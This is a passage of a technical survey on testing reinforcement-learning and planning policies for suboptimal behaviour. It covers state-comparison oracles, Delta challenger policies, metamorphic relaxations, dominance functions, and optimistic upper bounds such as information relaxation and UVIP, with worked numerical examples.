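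Neither lookahead nor Aras was consistently better. Among the states that the policy solved, lookahead confirmed 49 per cent as bugs in Blocksworld and Aras 20 per cent, while in Floortile Aras confirmed 49 per cent and lookahead 34 per cent.

If every action has an inverse, an even simpler alternative plan is to retrace the agent's steps to an earlier state and let the policy continue from there. Steinmetz and colleagues tried this too, but it confirmed bugs in at most 5 per cent of the solved states in any domain, because going back rarely gives a better plan than going on.

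### Comparing the policy with its own earlier versions

Developers often save intermediate versions of a policy as checkpoints during training. Sievers and colleagues compare the policy under test with these checkpoints, since even a version that is worse on average may be better in some states. In Childsnack, a planning problem about making and serving sandwiches, the tested policy solved 42 of 60 tasks, while picking the best of ten versions for each task solved 53.

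Sievers and colleagues' simplest oracle runs a rival policy from the test state and confirms a bug if the rival reaches the goal at a lower cost than the tested policy. It stops the run as soon as the rival's cost reaches that of the tested policy. For their experiments, they selected 20 rivals by performance on separate validation tasks, but tried at most five on each state to save time.

To choose these five, the oracle records how many times it has run each rival and how many bugs the rival has found. It runs the rivals with the highest success rates first. Every rival starts with a rate of 1, so that the oracle tries new ones early. A drawback is that a rival that finds no bugs on its first run drops to zero, and the oracle may not run it again while enough others have rates above zero.

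The extended oracle also compares policies partway through a run. It works backward from the end of the tested policy's run, and at each state it runs the rival policies with a probability of 30 per cent. If a rival finds a better way to the goal from one of these states, every earlier state on the run is also a bug, because the loss from an earlier state includes the losses that come after it. Starting from the end keeps the first comparisons short, at least if the policy reached the goal.

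With a discount factor, the gap can shrink when measured from earlier states. At γ = 0.9, a gap of 10 may be only 1.2 when measured from twenty steps earlier. A tester who uses discounting and a tolerance should therefore recalculate the gap for each earlier state before reporting it.

Sometimes two policies together beat both, even though neither comparison so far would find a bug. Suppose both policies pass through a junction on the way from the start to the goal:

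| Route | Start to junction | Junction to goal | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested policy | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Rival | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Rival, then tested policy | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The rival policy costs more than the tested policy both from the start (12 versus 10) and from the junction (9 versus 4). But following the rival to the junction and the tested policy from there costs only 7, so the tested policy has a gap of at least 3 at the start. This would be true even if the rival never reached the goal from the junction.

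To find such combinations, the extended oracle stores the lowest known cost to the goal for every state seen on any run. It also records which states led to each state and the cost of each step. When it finds a lower cost for a state, it adds the cost of the step leading there and checks whether the total improves the previous state's bound. If it does, the oracle repeats the check one step further back. In the example, the tested policy's run gives the junction a bound of 4. Passing this back along the rival's run gives the start a bound of 7, which is below 10 and confirms the bug without running the combined route.

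However, versions of the same policy may share weaknesses, so comparing them can miss avoidable failures. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the tested policy failed from 3,076 of the test states. Enforced Hill Climbing found a plan for 60 per cent of these, which shows that most of the failures were avoidable. The simple comparison with rival policies confirmed only 5 per cent as bugs, and the extended comparison 6 per cent.

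### Training a challenger on the policy's own test logs

Testers of a finished product may not have access to its checkpoints. *Learning from the Test*, by He and colleagues, presents Delta, a method that requires only running the policy and observing what it does. Delta trains a new policy, the challenger, on data from the tested policy.

Delta begins with two hours of ordinary safety testing, in which a program called CureFuzz varies the starting state to look for crashes and other failures, favouring unfamiliar situations. Delta records every state, action, reward and next state from these runs. It then trains the challenger on this fixed set of records by offline reinforcement learning, without further interaction with the environment.

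Delta runs both policies from the same starting states for another two hours and reports an "optimality issue" whenever the challenger collects more reward. It creates new starting states by slightly changing earlier ones, giving priority to those where the situation was unfamiliar, the challenger won, or the two policies behaved differently. In the main experiments, the policy and environment are deterministic, so each win by the challenger proves that the tested policy was suboptimal from that state.

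He and colleagues tried Delta on five standard environments. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in MountainCar it drives a weak car up a hill, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-part pendulum. Hopper and Walker2D are simulated robots with one and two legs. They compared three ways to train the challenger:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the recorded actions.
- Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) looks for the most rewarding actions among those similar to the recorded ones.
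- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its reward estimates for actions that are rare in the records.

The table gives the average number of issues per two-hour run, with the challengers' mean return in brackets.

| Environment | Tested policy's mean return | BC | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 79 (497.1) | 106 (496.0) | 84 (499.8) |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | 1,243 (−129.0) | 3,752 (−128.2) | 2,144 (−126.6) |
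| Acrobot | −81.3 | 2,900 (−83.7) | 5,450 (−84.2) | 4,811 (−83.3) |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 1,232 (3,173.4) | 1,739 (3,204.4) | 875 (3,173.8) |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 1,251 (3,961.3) | 1,543 (4,004.0) | 779 (3,996.5) |

BCQ found the most issues in every environment, averaging about 2,518 per environment. But CQL had a higher mean return than BCQ in the first three environments. In Acrobot, BCQ found the most issues despite having the lowest mean return of the three challengers.

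A challenger that behaves differently from the policy can be more useful for testing than one that is slightly better overall, because a challenger's mean return doesn't determine how often it wins. Suppose one challenger beats the policy by 2 points in 10 per cent of states and ties in the rest, so its mean return is 0.2 points higher than the policy's. Another wins by 1 point in 40 per cent of states and loses by 1.5 points in the others. Its mean return is 0.5 points lower than the policy's, but it finds four times as many bugs as the first.

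The average of 2,518 includes wins by the smallest margin, because Delta's tolerance was zero. Many issues also come from nearly identical starting states. When He and colleagues divided the space of starting states into a grid, the 3,752 issues in MountainCar fell into only 58 cells. Because Delta searches near earlier wins, the count doesn't measure what share of ordinary starting states are bugs.

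They also report that Delta found 50.2 per cent more issues than the best of three existing fuzzers, averaged over the environments. All four methods used the same BCQ challenger, so this comparison shows that Delta is better at choosing starting states. It doesn't measure how many bugs the challenger misses.

### When the challenger doesn't win

He and colleagues also write that if the challenger fails to outperform the agent under test (AUT), this "validates that the AUT is already near-optimal". This doesn't follow, because showing that a policy is near-optimal requires an upper bound on the optimal value, and Delta has none. If the tested policy scores 70 from some state and the challenger scores 68, the optimal value could still be 120.

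Their results show how far a challenger can fall short of the achievable return. They trained the tested policies further on the runs that the challengers had won. In Walker2D this raised the mean return from 3,925.5 to 4,399.3, a gain of about 474, although the best challenger had been ahead by only 79. In Acrobot all three challengers had a lower mean than the tested policy, by margins that could be due to chance, so comparing means would not have revealed any room for improvement. Further training still raised the tested policy's mean from −81.3 to −75.2.

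A challenger may lose simply because offline learning went badly. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several algorithms on Atari games, using data from a single policy in each case. The existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that supplied the data, and a new version of BCQ did better than the others. Delta's challengers roughly matched the tested policies, but in much smaller environments. A tester with a harder problem can't assume that challengers will do as well.

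The data may also lack the information that the challenger needs. Delta assumes that the tested policy always takes the same action in the same state, so two recorded runs that reach the same state continue identically, and the records never show what a different action would have done there. A challenger that strictly followed the recorded state-action pairs would reproduce the tested policy. To do better, it has to generalise, for instance by trying an action that the policy took in a similar state.

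Suppose a delivery robot always takes a long ramp instead of the lift next to it. However many starting squares the tester tries, the records will contain no trips in the lift. A challenger trained on them will probably take the ramp too. BCQ makes this especially likely, because it stays close to the recorded actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), which introduced BCQ, gives a good reason for this restriction, which is that the estimated value of an action can be arbitrarily wrong when there is no data on it. The restriction makes the challenger more reliable but also more likely to repeat the tested policy's mistakes.

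He et al. reply that thorough safety testing produces diverse data, and they recommend Delta only after such testing. They expect the challenger to join good parts of different runs into a better one (stitching). This is plausible when states are continuous and the parts need to fit only approximately, and the thousands of wins show that the challengers did find improvements. But CureFuzz varies only the starting states, and the policy still chooses every action. More testing would help if the robot took the lift from some squares, but if it never took the lift, the data would contain no example of it for the challenger to use.

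They also point out that the challenger doesn't have to be better overall, since a win from one state is enough to reveal a bug. That is a good defence of the issues Delta reports, but it doesn't help with the states where the challenger loses. Among the limitations, they acknowledge that a poorly trained challenger can miss real bugs, and they describe the reported count as a "sound-but-not-complete lower bound". This description is more accurate than the claim about near-optimal policies, which it contradicts. A challenger's failure to beat a policy would be better evidence if the tester knew how often the same kind of challenger beats policies with known faults.

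### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what the tester needs, where the computing time goes, and which bugs they are likely to miss.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main cost | Bugs it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | a formal model of the actions and the goal | a new search for each state | those in states too hard to search; with a fast planner, small amounts of wasted cost |
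| Aras | a formal model and a successful run of the policy | repeated searches around the plan | those whose remedy is a very different plan; all failures to reach the goal |
| Lookahead | a simulator that can try several actions from the same state | one policy run for each opening | mistakes that come later or that the policy keeps repeating |
| Policy comparison | checkpoints and a simulator that can start from any state on a run | several policy runs for each state | mistakes that the checkpoints have in common |
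| Delta | test logs and a simulator that can start from chosen states | one training run, then two policy runs for each state | mistakes for which the logs contain no better action |

A tester who has only a simulator usually cannot use the first two methods, because planners need an explicit description of what each action requires and changes. Delta is then a good option, since the computing time spent on training is spread over all the states that the tester examines. Lookahead needs no training, but takes a lot of computing time if the policy is slow or there are many possible actions.

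It makes sense to combine methods that get their alternatives from different sources. Floortile shows the opposite pattern to Sokoban. Enforced Hill Climbing found plans for 0.0 per cent of the 2,569 states from which the policy failed, while the extended comparison with rival policies confirmed 9.3 per cent as bugs. Sievers and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of oracle and let them share their stored bounds. They run the policy comparison only on states that the other oracles haven't confirmed, because the additional policy runs often make the comparison slower.

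## Bounds from comparing related states

Every method in the previous section looks for a better way to act from the tested state. Sometimes the policy's behavior from another state is enough to prove that a better way exists. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the door when it starts with six units of charge, but wanders until its battery is empty when it starts from the same square with ten. Extra charge doesn't rule out any move, so the robot could have repeated the moves that worked with six. The failure with ten units is therefore a bug, and confirming it took only two runs of the policy.

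### Checking a relation between two outputs

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it when they don't know a program's correct output. They run the program on two related inputs and check a relation that must hold between the outputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n, it must return r · (n + 1) for n + 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either factorial. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database query, which must not return fewer results when its conditions are loosened.

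If the relation fails, at least one output is wrong, but both may be wrong even if it holds. A factorial program that always returned zero would pass the test above. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes such relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

Earlier work on self-driving cars applied the idea to single actions, with rules such as slowing down by 25 per cent in rain. Whoever writes such a rule has to know how the right action changes with the weather. Eniser and colleagues instead compare the outcomes of whole runs in their work on relaxations, so the tester only has to know which of two states is easier.

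### When the policy does worse from the easier state

A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy that starts from s, there is a policy that starts from t and succeeds whenever the first would succeed under the same random events. The lowest achievable probability of failure is therefore no higher at t than at s.

Write P^π for the policy's probability of failure and P* for the lowest that any policy can achieve. If the policy fails more often from the easier state, then

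P^π(t) > P^π(s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

and t is a bug. The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy can do better than the optimum, and the third because t relaxes s. The policy's own result from the harder state thus provides the pessimistic bound for the easier one. The comparison doesn't show whether s is also a bug.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on three games and wrote the relaxations by hand:

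| Game | Task | To make a state easier | To make a state harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | drive along a two-lane road without a crash | remove a car ahead | add a car at a safe distance |
| LunarLander | land a spacecraft on its legs | lower the ground | raise the ground, within a safe limit |
| BipedalWalker | walk a two-legged robot across rough ground | smooth the ground | roughen the ground |

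For each test state, the basic oracle runs the policy from up to 500 harder versions, each with one random change. If the policy does better from any of them, the test state is a bug. When the policy succeeds from the test state, an extended oracle also creates easier versions and reports those from which the policy fails.

### Handling randomness

Eniser and colleagues used two oracles to handle randomness. One estimates the probability of failure from 50 runs per state. The other fixes the simulator's random seed so that the runs from both states face the same random events, and reports a seed-bug if the policy succeeds from the harder state but fails from the easier one. This second oracle needs only one run per state but proves less, as explained earlier. However, in LunarLander the 50-run comparison also confirmed 98 per cent of the reported seed-bugs.

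The 50-run comparison isn't a proof either, because the oracle makes so many comparisons. Suppose the lowest achievable probability of failure is 0.1 in the test state and in all 500 harder versions, and the policy achieves it everywhere. There is no bug, but the oracle reports one if any harder version's estimate is below the estimate for the test state. If all the runs are independent, this happens more than 99 per cent of the time. The risk is smaller when the harder versions do cause more failures. Eniser and colleagues considered 50 runs reasonable for their games after limited experiments, and left proper confidence bounds to future work.

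Highway was small enough to compute the right answers exactly. On average, the 50-run oracle reported 553.2 bugs, 94 per cent of the 588.7 that the exact oracle found. The fixed-seed oracle reported 71.2 of 79.8 seed-bugs, or 89 per cent. The second percentage is more reliable because comparisons with a fixed seed have no sampling error, while the 50-run oracle's count may include some false alarms. Both percentages come from one simple game, with hundreds of comparisons for each state.

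Eniser and colleagues also tried requiring the policy to choose the same action in the test state as in a harder version where it succeeded. This rule identified only 40.3 of the seed-bugs in Highway. In LunarLander, they used search to examine the states from which the policy crashed, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. If an oracle had reported every crash as a bug, at least half of its reports would therefore have been false.

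Christakis and colleagues ran their LunarLander policy ten times from each of two states, one with lower ground than the other, using the same ten seeds for each. They required at least as many successful landings on the lower ground as on the higher. Any violation implies a seed-bug, because for at least one seed the policy must have landed on the higher ground and crashed on the lower. In 10,000 tests they found 3,459 distinct violations on average.

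A later version, published by Eniser and colleagues in 2025, compares total reward and doesn't need a failure condition. It runs the policy N times from each of the two states and reports the easier state only if that state has the lower score in all N pairs of runs. If the scores from both states have the same distribution and the runs are independent, the probability of a report is at most 1 in 2^N, or about 0.1 per cent for N = 10. Because the rule requires all N pairs, a policy that scores lower from the easier state in 90 per cent of pairs still has a 65 per cent chance of going unreported when N = 10.

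### Measuring how much harder a state can be

A relaxation says only that one state is at least as easy as another. Eisenhut and colleagues use dominance functions, which put a number on the difference. They work with deterministic planning problems and minimise cost, so h*(s) is again the lowest cost of reaching the goal from s. A dominance function D assigns a number to each pair of states such that

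D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

whenever the goal is reachable from s. If D(s, t) = 3, then t costs at least 3 less to solve than s. If D(s, t) = 0, t costs no more than s, which is the case that relaxations cover. If D(s, t) = −2, t may be harder than s, but by at most 2. A value of −∞ means that the function provides no information about the pair.

Torralba's *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning* introduced dominance functions to reduce the work of optimal planners. A program can compute them from a formal description of the actions and the goal. They build on simulation between states. Whatever the delivery robot can do with six units of charge, it can also do with ten, and after each move it still has more charge than if it had started with six. The state with ten units therefore simulates the one with six, and any plan that works from six also works from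 ten. A dominance function extends this to cases where matching the other state's moves requires something extra, such as a detour around an obstacle.

Comparing all pairs of complete states would take too long, so the program divides the variables that describe a state into groups. For each group, it builds a smaller problem and calculates how much better one situation can be than another. D for two complete states is the sum of these values over the groups. For example, if t is at least 1 better than s in the first group and at most 3 worse in the second, D(s, t) = 1 − 3 = −2. The program does the calculations for each group once, before testing begins, and then only has to add the results to compare two states.

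### An example in costs

Suppose the policy solves s at cost 10 and t at cost 14, and D(s, t) = −2. Because the policy solves s at cost 10, h*(s) is at most 10. The value of D(s, t) means that h*(t) is at most 2 more than h*(s), so h*(t) is at most 12. The policy's cost on t is 14, so t is a bug with a gap of at least 2.

The general rule is that an upper bound u(s) on the cost of solving s gives an upper bound on the cost of solving t:

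h*(t) ≤ u(s) − D(s, t)

If the policy never reaches the goal from t, any finite bound obtained this way proves a bug. If t is easier than s by a known amount, the policy can have a bug at t even if its cost is lower there than at s. For example, if D(s, t) = 3 and the policy solves s at cost 10 and t at cost 9, then t has a solution that costs at most 7, which is less than the policy's 9.

The method shows that a plan better than the policy's exists, which is enough to confirm the bug, but it doesn't necessarily produce that plan. A developer who wants to see what the policy should have done still has to run a planner.

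This is consistent with Theorem 12, by which comparing two states adds nothing to the pessimistic bound on the tested state. The theorem assumes separate bounds for each state, whereas a dominance function limits the difference between two states. With only separate bounds, the tester in the example would know that s costs at most 10 and t at most 14, so the policy's run from t could be optimal. The dominance function rules this out, because if t cost 14, s would cost at least 12, but the policy solved s for 10. This gives t a new pessimistic bound of 12, and the ordinary rule for a single state then confirms the bug.

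Steinmetz and colleagues limited their negative result to the "exclusive use of such bounds" and suggested that ideas from software testing might help. Their method of retracing the agent's steps already used a bound on the difference in optimal cost between two states. If going back from t to s costs 2, the optimal cost from t is at most 2 more than from s.

### Creating states for comparison

The state-morphing oracle, the first of two oracles by Eisenhut and colleagues, creates new states to compare with the tested state t. It changes one variable of t, such as the position of one parcel, and keeps the new state s if D(s, t) is finite. It then runs the policy from up to ten of these states, chosen at random.

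Changing only one variable makes a useful comparison more likely, because the change affects only one group of variables. D is a sum over these groups, so a value of −∞ in any group makes the whole sum −∞.

The oracle stops a run as soon as the run can no longer prove a bug. In the example, the policy solves t at cost 14, and the optimal cost from t is at most 2 more than from s, so the oracle stops the run from s once its cost reaches 12.

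Even so, the policy runs take up most of the time. ASNets take 0.2 seconds per action, so ten runs of 100 actions take more than three minutes. Running the policy once on each of 500 versions of a state, the number Eniser and colleagues used in their games, would take almost three hours per state.

The new states don't have to be reachable from the problem's initial state. An unreachable state cannot cause a false alarm, because the dominance function holds for it too. But the policy may act badly in such a state, which makes the comparison less likely to prove anything.

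### Spreading one bound to many states

The second oracle, the bound-maintenance oracle, finds more bugs in practice. It compares each new state with those it has already tested, so the comparisons need no further policy runs. Like the later oracle of Sievers and colleagues, it stores the lowest known upper bound for each state and confirms a bug when that bound drops below the cost of the policy's run from the state.

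Each comparison between s and t can improve either state's bound using the other's, so a new test can reveal a bug in a state that the oracle tested earlier.

When the oracle confirms a bug in a state, it also passes the new bound backwards along the recorded policy runs that led to that state, adding the cost of each step as in the junction example. The dominance function can transfer a bound even between two states that no run connects.

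Bounds can also come from a planner or Aras, not just from policy runs. If the comparisons don't confirm a bug, the oracle can call either one and use any improvement to update the bounds of related states. Suppose a planner solves s for 7, where the policy needed 10. The table shows how this changes the bounds for three related states.

| State | Relation to s | Policy's cost | Bound before the search | Bound after the search |
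|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | – | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| t | at most 2 harder | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| w | at least 1 easier | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| q | the policy goes from q to s at cost 3 | 13 | 13 | 10 |

Before the search, only t was a confirmed bug, and its gap was known to be at least 2. After the planner searched from just one of the four states, all four were confirmed bugs, and the gap at t was known to be at least 5.

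The oracle can also run its own short search, which only has to reach a state that the oracle can compare with one it already knows, even if that state isn't the goal. If the search reaches x at cost 4, and x costs at most 1 more to solve than a state with an upper bound of 5, the starting state has a solution that costs at most 10. Eisenhut and colleagues limited this search to 1,000 states because further comparisons usually took more time than they were worth.

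### False relations and weak relations

When the only bounds come from policy runs, the outcome of a comparison depends on the policy's gap in both states. Let r be the slack of the relation, which is the amount by which D underestimates the true difference in cost:

r = h*(s) − h*(t) − D(s, t)

Substituting this into the bound shows that a tester with tolerance ε confirms t exactly when

Δ(t) > ε + Δ(s) + r

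The slack of the pessimistic bound is therefore the policy's gap at s plus the slack of the relation, r. Suppose the optimal costs in the example are 9 for s and 10 for t. The policy's gaps are then 1 at s and 4 at t. The optimal costs differ by 1, but the dominance function allowed for a difference of 2, so r = 1. The tester can prove a gap of only 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 at t.

For a valid relation, r is never negative. If a handwritten relation is false, r can be negative and cause false alarms. Suppose the policy's costs of 10 from s and 14 from t are both optimal, so t is 4 harder than s. A tester who believes that t is at most 2 harder will calculate a bound of 12 for t and report a bug that doesn't exist. In a bound-maintenance oracle, that false bound could spread to other states.

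Relations that look obvious can depend on details of the environment. In Highway, the agent can repeat the same actions after a car is removed, because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. If they reacted to each other, removing a slow car could let a fast one catch up with the agent and make a crash harder to avoid. The relations for the other two games are plausible but harder to prove, because a spacecraft above lower ground or a robot on smoother ground can't always succeed by repeating the same actions.

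A relation may also hold for one objective but not another. Lower ground gives a spacecraft more time to land safely, but if the reward function penalizes engine use, the longer descent may reduce the best achievable reward. A tester who switches from counting crashes to comparing rewards should therefore check the relations again. Automatically computed dominance functions avoid such mistakes if the formal model is correct, but Eisenhut and colleagues' method requires a deterministic model.

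A weak relation can make the tester miss a bug. If the tester can show only that t is at most 5 harder than s, the bound in the example rises from 12 to 15, above the policy's cost of 14, and the bug goes undetected. Gross and colleagues note that many metamorphic relations reveal few faults because they check something trivial or allow too much.

With a relaxation, D is zero, so r equals the whole difference in difficulty between the two states. This explains why Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes. A policy rarely does worse from a much easier state, even if it acts badly there. For example, removing one car may expose a bug that would stay hidden after removing ten.

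Because of the remaining term, Δ(s), the comparison can only find states where the policy's gap is larger than it is somewhere else. A policy whose cost is exactly 3 units above the optimum in every state will pass every comparison, and so will a policy that always crashes its spacecraft. Christakis and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested models that predict reoffending or assess credit. Four of the properties they checked held mainly because the inputs that the tests changed had almost no effect on the models' outputs.

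For the same reason, fewer reported bugs after retraining don't prove that a policy has improved, because it may have become worse in states where it used to do well. Eniser and colleagues (2025) used reported bugs as additional starting points for training. They compared bug counts only among policies with similar average rewards, which makes such a decline a less likely explanation for fewer bugs. Bug counts fell clearly in two of six games and slightly in two others, and the results were mixed in the remaining two.

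Search can find bugs that affect the policy equally in both states, because it provides a bound that doesn't depend on the policy. In the table above, comparing the policy's runs from s and w revealed no bugs, but the planner's route from s exposed bugs in both runs. Eisenhut and colleagues describe this combination of search and state comparison as going "strictly beyond metamorphic testing".

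## Clearing a policy with optimistic bounds

To clear a state by showing that it has no bug, the tester needs an optimistic bound U(s) that exceeds the policy's value there by at most the tolerance.

Optimistic bounds come from easier versions of the problem. If the agent can still do everything it could do before, and earns at least as much by doing it, the optimal value of the easier problem is at least V*(s). Valid bounds are therefore easy to find, but it is hard to find an easier problem that the tester can solve and whose optimal value isn't much higher than V*(s).

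### The largest reward at every step

The crudest simplification gives the agent the largest possible reward, R_max, at every step, whatever it does:

V*(s) ≤ R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max/(1 − γ)

*UVIP* (Belomestny, Levin and colleagues, 2021) includes two test problems that show how much the quality of this bound can vary. In its version of CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 10. A policy that always keeps the pole up for 50 steps scores at least about 9.95. A tester who tolerates a gap of 0.1 can therefore clear it without further work.

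In Chain, the agent walks along a row of states. It earns 10 when it reaches either end, which finishes the run, and 1 for any other step. With γ = 0.8, the bound is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. But the agent can collect the 10 only once, so the optimal value never exceeds 10 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

The bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. This horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

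A tester who knows all the transition probabilities can lower the bound by value iteration. Each pass replaces the bound in every state with the largest value, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the bounds in the next states. The result never falls below V*, and each pass multiplies the largest slack by at most γ. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent reduction in that slack takes 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Because each pass covers every state, this usually requires more computation than the tester can do.

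### Ignoring constraints

Planning researchers more often simplify a problem by dropping some of its rules. The result is an admissible heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high.

If the delivery robot could drive through shelves, it would need one move for each row and column between it and the door. So when the door is three rows and one column away, every real route takes at least four moves, and a policy that takes four is optimal. If a shelf forces the robot to take at least six moves, the bound is still four, so at zero tolerance the tester can't clear even an optimal policy.

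Planners can derive such heuristics from a formal model. A common simplification assumes that actions never undo anything, so a robot that moves to a new square also remains on the old one. The heuristic h^max simplifies this further by counting only the part of the goal that is hardest to reach. Suppose the robot has to visit one square three moves to its left and another five moves to its right. Then h^max is 5, although the shortest trip takes 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 moves. If some part of the goal is unreachable even in the simplified problem, h^max is infinite, which proves that the state is a dead end.

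A* search can turn a weak heuristic into a better bound. It adds the cost of each partial plan to the heuristic estimate of the remaining cost, and always extends the plan with the lowest total. If the search runs out of time, the lowest total among the unfinished plans is still a lower bound on the optimal cost. For example, if the policy's run costs 14 and the lowest total is 13 when the search stops, a tester with a tolerance of 1 can clear the state. A tester who runs A* to look for bugs should therefore keep the lowest total when the search fails.

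*Online Linear Programming with Replenishment* (2026) drops constraints in a different setting. A seller must accept or reject each order as it arrives, while new stock comes in. In the simplified problem, the seller can fill part of an order and only needs enough total stock by the end, so it can ship goods that haven't arrived yet.

The tester doesn't have to solve this problem exactly, because any price p per unit of stock gives an upper bound on the total value of the accepted orders. The bound is the price of all the stock plus, for each order worth more than p, the excess over p. A badly chosen price only makes the bound looser. Suppose there are two units of stock and three orders, worth 10, 7 and 4, which each need one unit. At p = 8 the bound is 16 + 2 = 18, and at p = 7 it is 14 + 3 = 17, which is the true optimum.

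The seller in this simplified problem also knows every order in advance. In a random environment, this can make the problem much easier.

### Letting the agent see the future

Suppose the agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss and earns 1 if it is right. The optimal value is 0.5. An agent that sees the coin first always earns 1, so 1 is a valid upper bound, with a slack of 0.5. Always guessing heads is optimal, but a tester with a tolerance of 0.1 can't clear that policy because its value is 0.5 below the bound. With 100 tosses, the optimal value is 50 and the bound is 100, so the slack grows with the length of the run.

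In a larger problem, the tester draws all the random events of a run in advance, finds the best actions for that run, and averages the results over many runs. Each run is then a deterministic problem, which is usually easier to solve. But El Shar and Jiang (2020) warn in *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* that the bound can be "quite loose". Balseiro and Brown (2019) describe the same limitation in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, noting that knowing the future is very valuable in many problems.

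Brown, Smith and Sun proposed a remedy in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. They let the agent see the future but subtract a penalty from its reward for using what it sees. In the coin example, the penalty is the agent's luck, meaning its reward minus the reward it could expect before the toss. A correct guess earns 1 and has a penalty of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which leaves 0.5. A wrong guess earns 0 and has a penalty of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which also leaves 0.5. Seeing the coin no longer helps, so the bound is 0.5, with no slack.

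For the general rule, write ω for all the random events of a run, R(a, ω) for the total reward of an action sequence a, and z(a, ω) for the penalty. Then

V*(s) ≤ E[ max over a of { R(a, ω) − z(a, ω) } ]

This holds for any penalty whose average is zero or less under every policy that cannot see the future, a condition that *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) states in terms of costs. Such a penalty does not lower the ordinary optimal policy's average return, so that policy still collects at least V*(s) on average. An agent that sees the future could copy that policy in every run, and may do better.

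### Why a good penalty removes the slack

A tester can build a valid penalty from any function W that assigns a number to each state. At each step, the penalty is the difference between W in the state that the agent reaches and the average of W over the states it might have reached:

z = sum over t of γ^(t+1) · ( W(s_{t+1}) − E[ W(s_{t+1}) given s_t and a_t ] )

This difference averages zero whatever the agent does, provided the agent doesn't know the future. The bound therefore remains valid even if W is a rough guess or the output of a neural network, as long as the tester computes the averages correctly.

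The best choice is W = V*. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the terms of the sum then cancel in pairs, and the penalised total of any action sequence is V*(s) minus the discounted losses of its actions. Losses are never negative, so the highest possible total is V*(s) in every run. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) explains that the ideal penalty exactly offsets the extra profit from seeing the future. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) proves the same result for discounted problems that never end.

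A tester who knew V* wouldn't need a bound. The policy's own value, V^π, is a practical substitute for V*, and *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* uses it to assess the policy.

Suppose the delivery robot must choose between two lifts. Each works half the time, independently of the other, and the robot learns whether a lift works only after choosing it. The robot can earn 10 with a working lift and nothing with a broken one, so V* = 5. The tested policy acts suboptimally after choosing a working lift and earns only 8, so V^π = 4. An agent that knows in advance which lifts work can choose a working one three quarters of the time.

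| Penalty based on | Total with a working lift | Total with a broken lift | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| the policy's values | 10 − (8 − 4) = 6 | 0 − (0 − 4) = 4 | 5.5 |
| the optimal values | 10 − (10 − 5) = 5 | 0 − (0 − 5) = 5 | 5 |

At a tolerance of 2, the bound of 7.5 leaves the policy undecided, because the gap could be as large as 3.5. The bound of 5.5 clears the policy, because the gap can then be at most 1.5.

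The penalty depends only on differences in W, so an error that is the same everywhere doesn't change it. If the policy earned 8 with a working lift and −2 with a broken one, it would fall short by 2 either way, and the bound would be exactly 5. Such a uniform shortfall causes no slack here, although comparing related states can never reveal it.

A deterministic environment has no random outcomes, so there is nothing to penalise and seeing the future doesn't make the problem easier. The tester has to solve the original problem or drop some other constraint.

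### UVIP

UVIP (upper value iterative procedure) uses this kind of penalty to bound the gap of any policy. It lets the agent see only one step ahead at a time.

The method looks for what Belomestny and colleagues call an upper solution. This is a function V^up that is at least as high in every state as the best result of looking one step ahead:

V^up(x) ≥ max over a of { r(x, a) + γ E[V^up(next state)] }

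Such a function can't be below V*. Looking ahead one step leaves it the same or lowers it, and repeating this leads to V*.

Suppose a tester checks every state and finds that changing the policy's next action never improves its value by more than d. Then V^π + d/(1 − γ) is an upper solution, so no gap exceeds d/(1 − γ). Adamczyk and colleagues prove a similar result for their regularised problem. With d = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1 when γ = 0.9, but the bound rises to 1 when γ = 0.99.

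UVIP uses sampled transitions to find a better upper solution. Its penalty is a martingale term, so called because, like the winnings in a fair game, it averages zero:

Φ(y) = V^π(y) − E[V^π(next state)]

Here y is the next state that the agent actually reaches. UVIP repeats the following update until the values settle:

V^up(x) ← E[ max over a of { r(x, a) + γ( V^up(y_a) − Φ(y_a) ) } ]

The maximum is inside the average, so for each draw of the random events, the agent sees the state y_a that each action a would lead to and then chooses. If the starting values are at least V*, for example R_max/(1 − γ), all later values are too.

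To run UVIP, the tester needs V^π, a discount factor below 1, and a simulator that can draw next states repeatedly from any state and action. For each state and action, the program draws one batch of next states to estimate the average in Φ and another for the average outside the maximum. If there are too many states to list, it does this at selected points and interpolates between them. For Acrobot, the two-part pendulum, Belomestny and colleagues used 4,000 points with batches of 150 and 100, or a million next states for each action.

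### How far UVIP can overstate the gap

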